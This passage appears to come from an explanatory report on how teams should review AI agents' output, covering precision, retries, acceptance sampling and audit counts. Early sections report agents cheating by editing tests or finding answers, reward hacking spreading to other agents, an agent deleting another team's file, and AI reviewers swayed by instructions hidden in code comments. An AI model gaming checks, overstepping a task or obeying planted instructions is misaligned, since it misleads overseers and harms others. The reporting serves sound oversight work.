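An ordinary test is much easier to pass without doing the work. An agent may edit the test, write code that recognises the test's inputs, or look up the expected answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds information that the task wasn't meant to provide. An agent that finds the published fix for an old software issue may deliver a correct patch, but its success is weak evidence that it can fix new issues. If that happens in a pilot, the estimate of p will be too high.

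Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%.

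Suppose the running example's agent still succeeds 40% of the time, and every cheating run is wrong but passes the check. The check also still passes 30% of the other wrong attempts. The share of correct attempts in the reviewer's queue would then be 67% at a cheating rate of 0.8%, 62% at 8.0%, and 55% at 18.6%.

Gray Swan's rates aren't values of b, however, because they give the share of all runs that involved cheating, while b is the share of wrong runs that are accepted. The scenarios also include behaviour that a test of the output might miss. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The output met the request, so only someone who looked at the agent's actions would have seen the harm.

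Cheating can also spread from one attempt to the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

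The formulas for coverage and precision assume that attempts at a task are independent. Vaid's results suggest that attempts that share a record of earlier work may not be independent. A team can start each run from a clean copy and describe an earlier failure in the instructions without including the rejected output. It can also keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them.

The check also needs testing. Farrag found that the published code for one benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. The benchmark has 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs, and every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Running a few known-bad attempts through the check would have exposed this in minutes.

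### Should agents replace human code review?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most code changes. Monperrus says agents can find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to colleagues at a lower cost than people can. He calls it a "dead end" to have agents write code that people must approve, because reviewers can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

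The argument combines earlier work and includes no new experiment. Much of its evidence for agents' ability comes from benchmarks that count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the patches that pass one of those benchmarks.

AI reviewers miss defects, and may miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus proposes a panel of different agents that must all agree, specialised models for security, and reviewers trained to flag uncertain judgements. Requiring unanimity avoids the problem Iyengar found with majority votes, because adding a judge can never increase the number of wrong acceptances. A wrong patch is still accepted if every judge misses the error. In the Django study, all three models at all three effort settings accepted three additional patches, at least two of which were wrong.

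Defenders of AI review can answer that people also miss a lot. The programmers in the experiments described earlier accepted about half of the wrong work. That is no better than Opus did on Django patches for 12 cents, although the tasks were too different to compare directly.

Unlike a person, an AI reviewer can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in a code comment that tell it to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that this problem isn't fully solved, which is a strong reason to keep a person involved when outsiders can submit code. Another objection is that nobody is accountable for a change that only a machine has approved. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in planning software and monitoring it after release, with a person deciding the risky cases.

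That reply depends on people who can still judge the risky cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who mostly supervise automated systems lose the skills and knowledge of context they need when something goes wrong. They conclude that organisations should support reviewers better, for instance by rotating duties and making sure people keep practising the work itself. A team that followed Monperrus would need similar measures, because its reviewers would see few ordinary changes.

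The running example shows how much the answer depends on the errors that remain after screening. Suppose an AI reviewer judges the attempts that pass the original check, and a person could then review the ones it accepts. If the person's errors are independent of the machines', human review is worth the time only when L exceeds the value in the last column.

| AI reviewer after the check | Share of accepted work that is wrong without a person | Human review pays if L exceeds |
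|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 22 minutes |
| As accurate as Opus on Django patches | 19% | about 140 minutes |
| As accurate as Farrag's reviewers on short programs | 0.5% | about 190 hours |

For routine changes at the accuracy in the bottom row, Monperrus is right that mandatory human review takes more time than it saves. At the accuracy measured on Django patches, human review is still worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than a few hours. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the machines, L must be higher for human review to be worthwhile, and improving the tests may be a better investment.

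## More attempts or a more reliable agent

A team that wants more correct work per hour of review can buy more attempts from its current agent, an agent that succeeds more often, or a review that misses fewer mistakes. In the running example, the more reliable agent is usually the best purchase, and more attempts are the worst.

### Three purchases compared

Suppose the reviewer keeps checking attempts until they accept one. With the example's agent, precision is still 75% and each accepted attempt still takes 83 minutes of review.

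If the team switches to an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, then out of every 100 attempts the same reviewer accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Precision rises to 63/69, or 91%, and each accepted attempt takes 58 minutes. If the team instead keeps its agent and cuts the false acceptance rate from 20% to 5%, the reviewer accepts 36 correct attempts and 3 wrong ones. Precision is then 36/39, or 92%, but each accepted attempt takes 103 minutes.

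To compare the purchases in one unit, add the later cost of wrong acceptances. With s as the share of attempts the reviewer accepts, the average total time per task is

T = R/s + (1 − precision) × (H + L).

H appears in the last term because L is net of the manual work that the attempt seemed to save.

| Purchase | Precision | Review time per accepted attempt | Total time, L = 240 | Total time, L = 600 |
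|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts from the same agent | 75% | 83 min | 203 min | 293 min |
| A more reliable agent (p = 70%) | 91% | 58 min | 100 min | 131 min |
| A more accurate review (b = 5%) | 92% | 103 min | 139 min | 167 min |

Using a better agent and making the review more accurate have nearly the same effect on precision. Raising p from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds that an accepted attempt is correct by 3.5, and cutting b from 20% to 5% multiplies them by 4. The two changes have opposite effects on the time each task takes, because the reviewer accepts more attempts with a better agent and fewer with a more accurate review. In a 30-hour reviewing week, the reviewer could finish about 31 tasks with the better agent and 17 with the more accurate review, compared with 21 now.

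More attempts alone save little time. With L at 240, checking one attempt and doing the task by hand after a rejection takes 222 minutes on average. Allowing unlimited retries saves only 19 minutes, and switching agents saves another 103. With L at 600, retries increase the average time, and the team should do the task by hand, which takes 240 minutes, unless it can improve the agent or the review.

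The better agent may also cost more to run. At GDPval's rate of 90 cents a minute for an expert's time, 103 minutes are worth about $93. Each accepted attempt takes 1.45 runs, so with L at 240, switching still saves money even if each run costs $60 more.

### Varying the assumptions

The comparison assumes that the more accurate review takes no extra time, which favours that review, and that the better agent's mistakes are no harder to spot, which favours that agent. The next table relaxes both assumptions.

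| Assumption | Precision | Review time per accepted attempt | Total time, L = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent succeeds only 50% of the time | 82% | 73 min | 160 min |
| Better agent's mistakes are harder to spot (b = 40%) | 84% | 53 min | 130 min |
| Review improves through longer reading (74 minutes) | 92% | 191 min | 228 min |
| Review improves through a stricter standard (a = 68%) | 90% | 132 min | 179 min |
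| Better agent and more accurate review together | 98% | 62 min | 73 min |

If the more accurate review takes no extra time, a new agent has to succeed about 56% of the time to match it. If the reviewer has to read for longer to be more accurate, even an agent that succeeds 50% of the time is a much better choice.

A more reliable agent may make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, one checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models contradicted themselves more often, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

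That checker's false acceptance rate rose by a factor of 2.6, from 32% to 83%. If b rose by the same factor in the running example, from 20% to 52%, the better agent's precision would be 80% and its total time 146 minutes. Its precision would fall to the old agent's 75% only if b reached 70%. With L at 240, the better agent would take slightly less time than the old one even if the reviewer caught none of its mistakes (198 minutes against 203), but nearly a third of the accepted work would be wrong.

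Rarer mistakes may also make the reviewer less alert, as described earlier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that better accuracy can increase total harm if the amount of work grows faster than the error rate falls. In its example, AI triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the running example, wrong acceptances would rise only if the better agent led the team to delegate 2.9 times as many tasks.

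### When no number of retries is enough

Suppose a stronger agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability q. If

q > pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

then the stronger agent's unreviewed first attempts are correct more often than the weaker agent's reviewed work, however many attempts the reviewer checks. The right side is the weaker agent's precision after review, which more attempts don't raise.

In the running example, the right side is 75%, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would deliver correct work more often without review than the base agent does with 83 minutes of review per task.

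A stronger agent that fails this test can still be the better choice, because the team can review its work too. The 70% agent fails the test, but its precision after review is 91%.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the limit is the average per-task precision, which can be far below the precision of first attempts. With the earlier agent that never succeeds on half its tasks, a reviewer who keeps checking attempts until they accept one for every task ends up with correct work only 47% of the time, which is worse than using an agent that succeeds on half of all tasks without review.

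The test also leaves out manual work. A reviewer who checks one attempt from the base agent, and does the task by hand if they reject it, ends up with wrong work on only 12% of tasks but spends 165 minutes per task.

Coverage sets a second limit, even for a perfect reviewer. If a stronger agent succeeds on 85% of tasks and a weaker one can solve only 79% however many attempts it makes, better selection can't raise the weaker agent above 79%.

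### The Princeton study

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed a set of tests. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python tasks. Each task has a few original tests and a much larger set of extra ones. The original tests served as the imperfect check, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extra tests.

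The researchers used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing programs. On MBPP+ they used at least 50. After they removed tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 tasks remained from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Command and GPT-4o. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

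The paper calls the share of passing programs that are wrong a false positive rate, but this is 1 minus precision, not b, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. The two can move in opposite directions. In Iyengar's later figures, tests pass a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, but a larger share of its passing programs can still be correct. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

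The study also measured how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The score was 0 if no program passed, and attempts themselves carried no penalty. The researchers shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times and averaged the score for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts.

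The best limit on attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the reward for a success, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Later passes were wrong more often because the easy tasks were already solved. The error rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for Code Llama, which made many more attempts worthwhile for Code Llama when the penalty was small. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

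A simplified model in the paper shows how quickly the balance can change. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. It assumes the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The table is calculated from those values.

| Attempt | Precision if the tests pass it | Worth making if a mistake costs less than |
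|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 5.1 times the gain from a success |
| 2 | 58% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 42% | 0.7 times |

When the cost is ten times the gain, the best number of attempts in the paper's model is zero for almost all of the language models. A human reviewer would have to stop even sooner, because these figures don't count the time spent checking.

### What later evidence adds

The checks in the Princeton study were human-written tests that never rejected a correct program. The algebra applies to any checker with a constant error rate, but the measured rates and attempt limits don't carry over to human reviewers. A reviewer might notice signs of a wrong program that tests don't measure. For example, wrong programs that passed the tests followed instructions on naming, commenting and line length less often than correct programs did, though nobody has tested whether reviewers can use this.

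Other evidence suggests that precision can have a low ceiling with human review too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so their true acceptance rate was 90% and their false acceptance rate was 56%. If a reviewer with those rates checked the running example's agent, only 52% of the accepted work would be correct. An agent that succeeded on more than 52% of its attempts would produce a higher share of correct work without any review.

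Iyengar, whose formula gives the same precision ceiling as the Princeton test, also found that the best choice of models depends on how they are priced. On programming-contest problems, using only the strongest model was the best plan when it cost the same per token as a smaller model or only moderately more. When prices rose in proportion to model size, using only the strongest model fell 0.9 percentage points short of the best plan.

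Good checking can bring a weak model close to a stronger one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which shrank the gap between the two models from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Over all the problems, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combining many weak checkers brought a system of 8-billion-parameter models within 1.6% of a 70-billion-parameter model that used majority voting. With 70-billion-parameter models, the same method beat o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by 1.0%.

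*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for retries. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The same model then judged the patches and compared them in pairs, without seeing the benchmark's tests. This raised the share of issues solved from 67.0% with a single attempt to 76.4%, the same as the published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. A cheaper version of the selection solved 76.2% at $1.10 per issue, against a reported $1.05 for Opus. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the cost comparison is approximate.

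This result is compatible with the Princeton test, because the stronger model's success rate was low enough for the weaker model to match with selected patches. At least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0% of issues, and doubling the number of attempts raised this only to 79.2%. Of the issues the system failed to solve, 89% had no correct patch to choose. Sixteen attempts therefore could not match an agent that solved more than about 80% of issues in one attempt, however well they were reviewed.

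### When more attempts are worth buying

More attempts are worthwhile when wrong ones are easy to recognise. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested Blocksworld, a puzzle that asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange stacked blocks. The first attempt solved 59.5% of the puzzles. Five attempts, with a simple program checking each plan, solved 99.0%, so a stronger agent could have raised the result by at most one percentage point.

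A very low false acceptance rate matters most when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts at a problem that would take a person 100 hours. It could be worth doing 50 reviews of 40 minutes each to find a correct attempt. But a reviewer who accepts 20% of wrong attempts would accept about 11 wrong ones for every correct one, so only 8% of accepted attempts would be correct. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer could accept only one in every 1,000 wrong attempts. Proof checkers can do this, but people reading long documents probably can't.

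Retries also help only if failures are at least partly independent. Eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano solved 79% of issues, but they would have solved nearly all of them if every issue had been equally hard for it. Adding a different agent helps less than its own success rate suggests. When Iyengar combined two small models on mathematics problems, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures had been independent.

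Sometimes a team already has the best agent it can get, because of price, privacy rules or the difficulty of the work. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues had not been solved by any of 175 submitted systems. For tasks like these, switching to another existing agent helps no more than retrying, and the team has to wait for a better agent, divide the task into smaller parts or do it by hand.

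With a poor selector, several attempts can produce a worse result than one. On CommonGen, which asks for a sentence containing every word on a list, the first attempt succeeded 80.5% of the time. Using AI comparisons to choose among five attempts lowered this to 73.0%, because the comparisons didn't reliably favour sentences with all the required words. Better information can help a selector. When an AI judge chose among eight patches per issue from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving it access to the project's code raised the share of issues solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

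Running more attempts is a poor choice when the reviewer can't recognise the agent's mistakes, when the agent fails on the same tasks every time, or when a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a success does good. It also doesn't help when the reviewer has no time left in the week to check them.

### A procedure for choosing

A team can make the decision in this order:

1. **Define success and its value.** Decide what the task's owner would accept, then estimate H, R and L. Use retries only where a rejected attempt leaves no lasting changes.

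2. **Run a pilot with each agent under consideration.** Make at least two attempts per task, and measure p, a, b and how strongly attempts at the same task succeed or fail together. Don't assume that a newer agent is steadier because its benchmark score is higher. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, and that even leading models give only modestly consistent results across runs.

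3. **Add any cheap machine check.** Measure the human reviewer's a and b again on attempts that pass it, and use the share of those attempts that are correct as p in the next steps.

4. **Drop agents that aren't worth reviewing.** An agent needs a success rate above the break-even rate derived earlier, (R + bL)/(aH + bL). If no agent passes, improve the check or do the work by hand.

5. **Compare the remaining agents by total time.** Use the formula for T with each agent's own b, and add the cost of its runs. If one agent's single-attempt success rate exceeds another's precision after review, more attempts from the weaker agent can't make up the difference.

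6. **If precision is still too low, improve the review.** Try a stricter standard first, because it needs no new staff or tools. If the remaining mistakes look correct to the reviewer, add better tests or a second reviewer with different knowledge.

7. **Set a limit on attempts.** After each rejection, estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed, and stop when it falls below the rate in step 4. If the pilot is too small to estimate this, allow one review when L is several hours and up to three when mistakes are cheap.

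8. **Repeat the pilot when the agent, the check or the kind of task changes.** A new agent may succeed more often and still make mistakes that the reviewer is less able to see.

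## Accepting a batch after inspecting a sample

The insurer whose agent has updated 2,000 claims would need 1,333 hours to read them all at 40 minutes each. Acceptance sampling, which Dodge and Romig developed for factories, avoids most of that reading. The reviewer inspects a random sample of m outputs and accepts the whole batch if they reject at most c of them. Statisticians call the pair (m, c) a sampling plan.

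This method suits an agent whose work is already mostly right. In the running example, 25% of the work that the reviewer accepts is wrong, and a batch with that error rate would fail any reasonable sampling plan. But if an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its outputs then go through the machine check described earlier, only about 1.6% of the outputs that pass are wrong.

### Choosing a plan

The team first defines the batch. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a standard definition, which requires the items in a batch to come from conditions that are uniform for sampling purposes. For an agent, that means one model, one set of instructions and tools, and one kind of task. The team also defines a defect, for instance as any claim its owner would send back. A claim with several mistakes then counts as one defect.

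The team next chooses a tolerable defect rate, at which it wants to accept the batch, and an intolerable one, at which it wants to reject it. Full review takes R minutes per output and saves L minutes for each defect found. If the reviewer makes no errors, full review is worthwhile only when the defect rate exceeds R/L. If R is 40 and L is 1,000, this threshold is 4%. The two rates should lie on either side of the threshold, for example at 1% and 8%. The closer together they are, the larger the sample must be. In one of the textbook's examples, which has a batch of 500 items and a tolerable rate of 5%, lowering the intolerable rate from 15% to 8% increases the sample from 51 items to 226.

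A sample may not reflect the whole batch, so the team also sets two risks. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch at the tolerable rate, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting one at the intolerable rate. The textbook gives the usual values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

If the true defect rate is d and the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of accepting the batch is

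P = Σ [m! / (i!(m − i)!)] × d^i × (1 − d)^(m−i), summed from i = 0 to c.

The two risks give two equations with no simple solution, so a computer has to search for m and c (NIST, *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*). *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes an easy way to search. The search starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If the producer's risk is then too high, the search raises c by one and repeats.

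| Rejections allowed (c) | Smallest sample that passes an 8% batch at most 10% of the time | Chance of rejecting a 1% batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 25% |
| 1 | 48 | 8% |
| 2 | 65 | 3% |

The plan is therefore to inspect 65 outputs, which takes 43 hours, and accept the batch if at most two are rejected. (The common Poisson approximation gives 67 outputs.)

The team should solve for m and c together, because the obvious cut-off rejects too many acceptable batches. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Acceptance Testing*, accepts a batch if the share of defects in the sample is no higher than the tolerable rate of 1%. With 100 items and one defect allowed, this rule rejects 26% of batches that are exactly at the tolerable rate. Doubling the sample to 200 items, with two defects allowed, raises that to 32%.

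Once the agent has finished, the team draws the 65 outputs at random from the whole batch rather than taking the first 65, because an agent's mistakes can cluster in one run or one type of claim. If the inspector finds more than two defects, the team reviews all the remaining outputs.

### What the plan does at each defect rate

The operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a plan accepts a batch at each true defect rate. The second column below gives this curve for the (65, 2) plan. The other columns use formulas from NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* for a policy of fully reviewing every batch that fails. They assume a batch of 2,000, an inspector who makes no mistakes, and a team that corrects every defect it finds.

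| True defect rate | Batch passes | Outputs reviewed, on average | Defects left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 118 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 86% | 338 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 69% | 664 | 2.0% |
| 4% | 52% | 1,003 | 2.0% |
| 6% | 24% | 1,528 | 1.4% |
| 8% | 10% | 1,808 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4% | 1,930 | 0.3% |

The average share of outputs that are still defective after inspection never exceeds about 2%, whatever the agent's defect rate, because the worst batches nearly always get a full review. But if every batch has a defect rate of 4%, the team reviews half of all outputs, and which batches pass depends only on chance. Sampling saves the most review work when most batches are good and the occasional bad one is clearly bad.

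Batch size hardly affects the sample size needed. The same 65 inspections would be enough for a batch of 20,000 claims, although if that batch failed, there would be ten times as many claims to review. For small batches, a version of the formula that accounts for sampling without replacement is more accurate.

The consumer's risk is the probability that a bad batch will be accepted. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) distinguishes this risk from the probability that an accepted batch is bad, which also depends on how common bad batches are. Suppose the consumer's risk is 10%. If half of the insurer's batches have 1% defects and half have 8%, about 9% of the accepted batches are bad. If nine out of ten have 8% defects, 48% of the accepted batches are bad.

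### When the inspector makes mistakes

The running example's reviewer rejects 10% of correct outputs and misses 20% of defects. The share of outputs that such a reviewer rejects, called the apparent defect rate, is

d(1 − b) + (1 − d)(1 − a).

A batch with 1% defects appears to have 10.7%, and one with 8% appears to have 15.6%. The (65, 2) plan then accepts the batch with 1% defects only about 2.5% of the time. Even a batch with no defects would pass less than 4% of the time, so the team would review almost everything.

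Engineers worked out these effects in the 1970s. According to *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005), Ayoub and colleagues published formulas in 1970 for the defects that remain, and the amount of inspection needed, when inspectors miss defects. Collins and colleagues extended the analysis to the probability of acceptance in 1973. *The economic effects of inspector error on attribute sampling plans* (Bennett, Case and Schmidt, 1974) compared the cheapest plans with and without inspection errors. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a 1974 Virginia Tech dissertation, also calculated the extra cost of using a plan designed for error-free inspection when inspectors make errors.

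A plan that allows for the reviewer's errors has to distinguish 10.7% from 15.6% instead of 1% from 8%. For each kind of reviewer, the table shows the smallest plan that keeps both risks within their limits.

| Reviewer | Apparent rate, 1% batch | Apparent rate, 8% batch | Outputs inspected | Rejections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.0% | 8.0% | 65 | 2 |
| Misses 20% of defects, never rejects correct work | 0.8% | 6.4% | 82 | 2 |
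| Rejects 10% of correct work, misses nothing | 10.9% | 17.2% | 257 | 36 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 10.7% | 15.6% | 410 | 54 |

False rejections cause more trouble than missed defects. In a good batch, the reviewer who makes both kinds of mistake rejects about 44 of the 410 outputs, and only three of those are defective. Inspecting the 410 outputs would take 273 hours.

The larger plan also works only if the team knows a very precisely. If the reviewer accepts 88% of correct work instead of 90%, the plan rejects a good batch about 35% of the time. If the true figure is 92%, it accepts a bad batch about 40% of the time. A pilot with 50 known-good items is too small to measure a to within two percentage points. Duffuaa and Khan add that inspectors' error rates change with fatigue and the time allowed, although most of the literature assumes they are fixed.

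Having a second reviewer re-examine each rejection before it counts takes far less time. Suppose the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently. An output counts as defective only if both reject it, which happens to 1% of correct outputs and 64% of wrong ones. The team then needs to inspect only 152 outputs and can allow five confirmed rejections. The second reviewer would reread 16 to 24 of those outputs, bringing the total to about 115 hours instead of 273. If a test can settle each disputed rejection for certain, the 82-output plan is enough.

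This reverses the two-reviewer rule for single tasks, which required both people to accept an attempt. The rule is different for batches because a few false rejections can trigger the review of 2,000 outputs.

### Estimating the true defect rate

A team may also want to know how many defects the batch contains. Solving the formula for the apparent defect rate gives

d = (share rejected − (1 − a)) / (a − b).

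Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges.

If the running example's reviewer rejects 60 of 400 outputs, the apparent rate is 15% and the estimated true rate is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.70, or 7.1%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 12%. Error in a also matters, since the estimate would be 4.4% if a were 88% and 9.7% if it were 92%. If the reviewer had rejected only 8%, the formula would give a negative rate, which can happen by chance or because the reviewer accepts more correct work than the pilot suggested.

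*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, and a way to allocate the pilot's items that narrows it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when a − b is small. With the error rates that Kaufman and Murali measured for programmers judging assertions, a − b is only 0.23, so each percentage point of error in the share rejected shifts the estimate by more than four points.

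The same paper warns that reusing a reviewer's error rates for a different model assumes the reviewer judges both models' work equally well. This is doubtful when stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. The paper also describes PPI++, a method that doesn't need this assumption. An auditor establishes the true defect rate in a random sample of the new work, and the reviewer's verdicts on the rest help refine that figure.

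### How many clean audits justify ending full review

Suppose a team has been reviewing every output and finding no defects. It wants to stop once it can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below some target d. Rearranging the earlier formula for checks that produce no failures gives m, the number of clean audits it needs in a row:

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d), or about 3/d.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators use it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. If the auditor misses a fraction b of defects, the number of audits needed rises to about 3/(d(1 − b)).

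| Target defect rate | Clean audits, nothing missed | Clean audits, 20% of defects missed | Time for the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 49 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 124 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 249 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 2,496 hours |

If the target is the defect rate at which full review stops being worthwhile, the total audit time is about 3L, however long each review takes. With L at 1,000 minutes, the team needs 75 clean audits of 40 minutes each, or 50 hours. These can be reviews the team was doing anyway, but it should decide in advance which ones count, because an agent with any defect rate below 100% will eventually produce 75 clean reviews in a row.

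Even a good agent, with a true defect rate of 0.5% (half the 1% target), would have only a 22% chance of passing 299 audits without a defect. If the team finds one defect, it could continue to 473 audits and end full review if it finds no more. But adding this second chance to the 299-audit rule raises the probability of wrongly ending full review at a true defect rate of 1% from 5% to 7.6%.

Small batches need slightly fewer audits, because the checked outputs are a large part of the whole. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, calculate that if an auditor checks 50 records from a database of 300 and all are correct, there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the database's records are wrong. If the auditor finds one wrong record, the required sample rises to 77, and if two, to 101. Their method assumes that every possible number of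 wrong records was equally likely before the audit.

The number of audits needed also depends on what they are meant to show. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff still understand the research that AI does for them. It reports that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail. By the same formula, that chance drops to 16% if only 1% would fail. A small audit can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it can't show that an agent is safe to leave unchecked.

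A clean record is also no evidence of quality if the checker can't detect the defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one test set, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge often noted problems, such as an order that the agent mishandled after the customer confirmed it, but the gate didn't use its notes. For these defects, the gate's b was close to 100%. No number of clean results would have justified ending human review, and the correction formula can't recover the true rate from a checker that never rejects anything.

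### A test on annotated data

Klie and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Apple, applied acceptance sampling to a similar problem. People label large collections of text to train AI systems, usually in batches, and an expert must decide whether each batch is accurate enough.

The researchers used two collections in which earlier work had identified labelling errors. In CoNLL 2003, where the labels mark names of people, places and organisations, 6.4% of 3,380 sentences contained a labelling error. In IMDB, where the labels say whether a film review is positive or negative, 2.0% of 24,799 reviews were mislabelled. The researchers simulated 1,000 inspections under each of two standards. The strict standard distinguished a 1% error rate from a 3% rate, with risks of 1% and 10%. The relaxed standard distinguished a 2% error rate from a 5% rate, with risks of 5% and 20%.

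The table compares a fixed sample, a plan that can stop early, and the sample needed to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point (strict) or two (relaxed). The sample sizes for estimation are given as ranges because they depend on the error rate the planner expects.

| Collection | Standard | Fixed sample | Stopping early, average | Estimating the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | Strict | 585 | 92 | 803 to 1,389 |
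| CoNLL 2003 | Relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 to 443 |
| IMDB | Strict | 682 | 462 | 992 to 1,993 |
| IMDB | Relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 to 501 |

The plans correctly rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time under both standards. They accepted IMDB most of the time under the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, IMDB's error rate lay between the tolerable and intolerable rates, and the results were inconclusive.

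Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate. Much of that saving comes from stopping early. Under the relaxed standard, a fixed sample needed about as many inspections as estimating the error rate with the smaller sample. The saving also depends on how precise the estimate has to be. An estimate provides more information than a decision to accept or reject the batch.

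The researchers hadn't yet tried the method in a live project. The study also assumes that the expert's judgement is correct, and inspection errors would change the results a great deal. With the running example's reviewer, the strict standard would require distinguishing apparent rates of 10.7% and 12.1%, which would take about 6,600 inspections, nearly twice the number of sentences in CoNLL 2003.

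### Mixed batches

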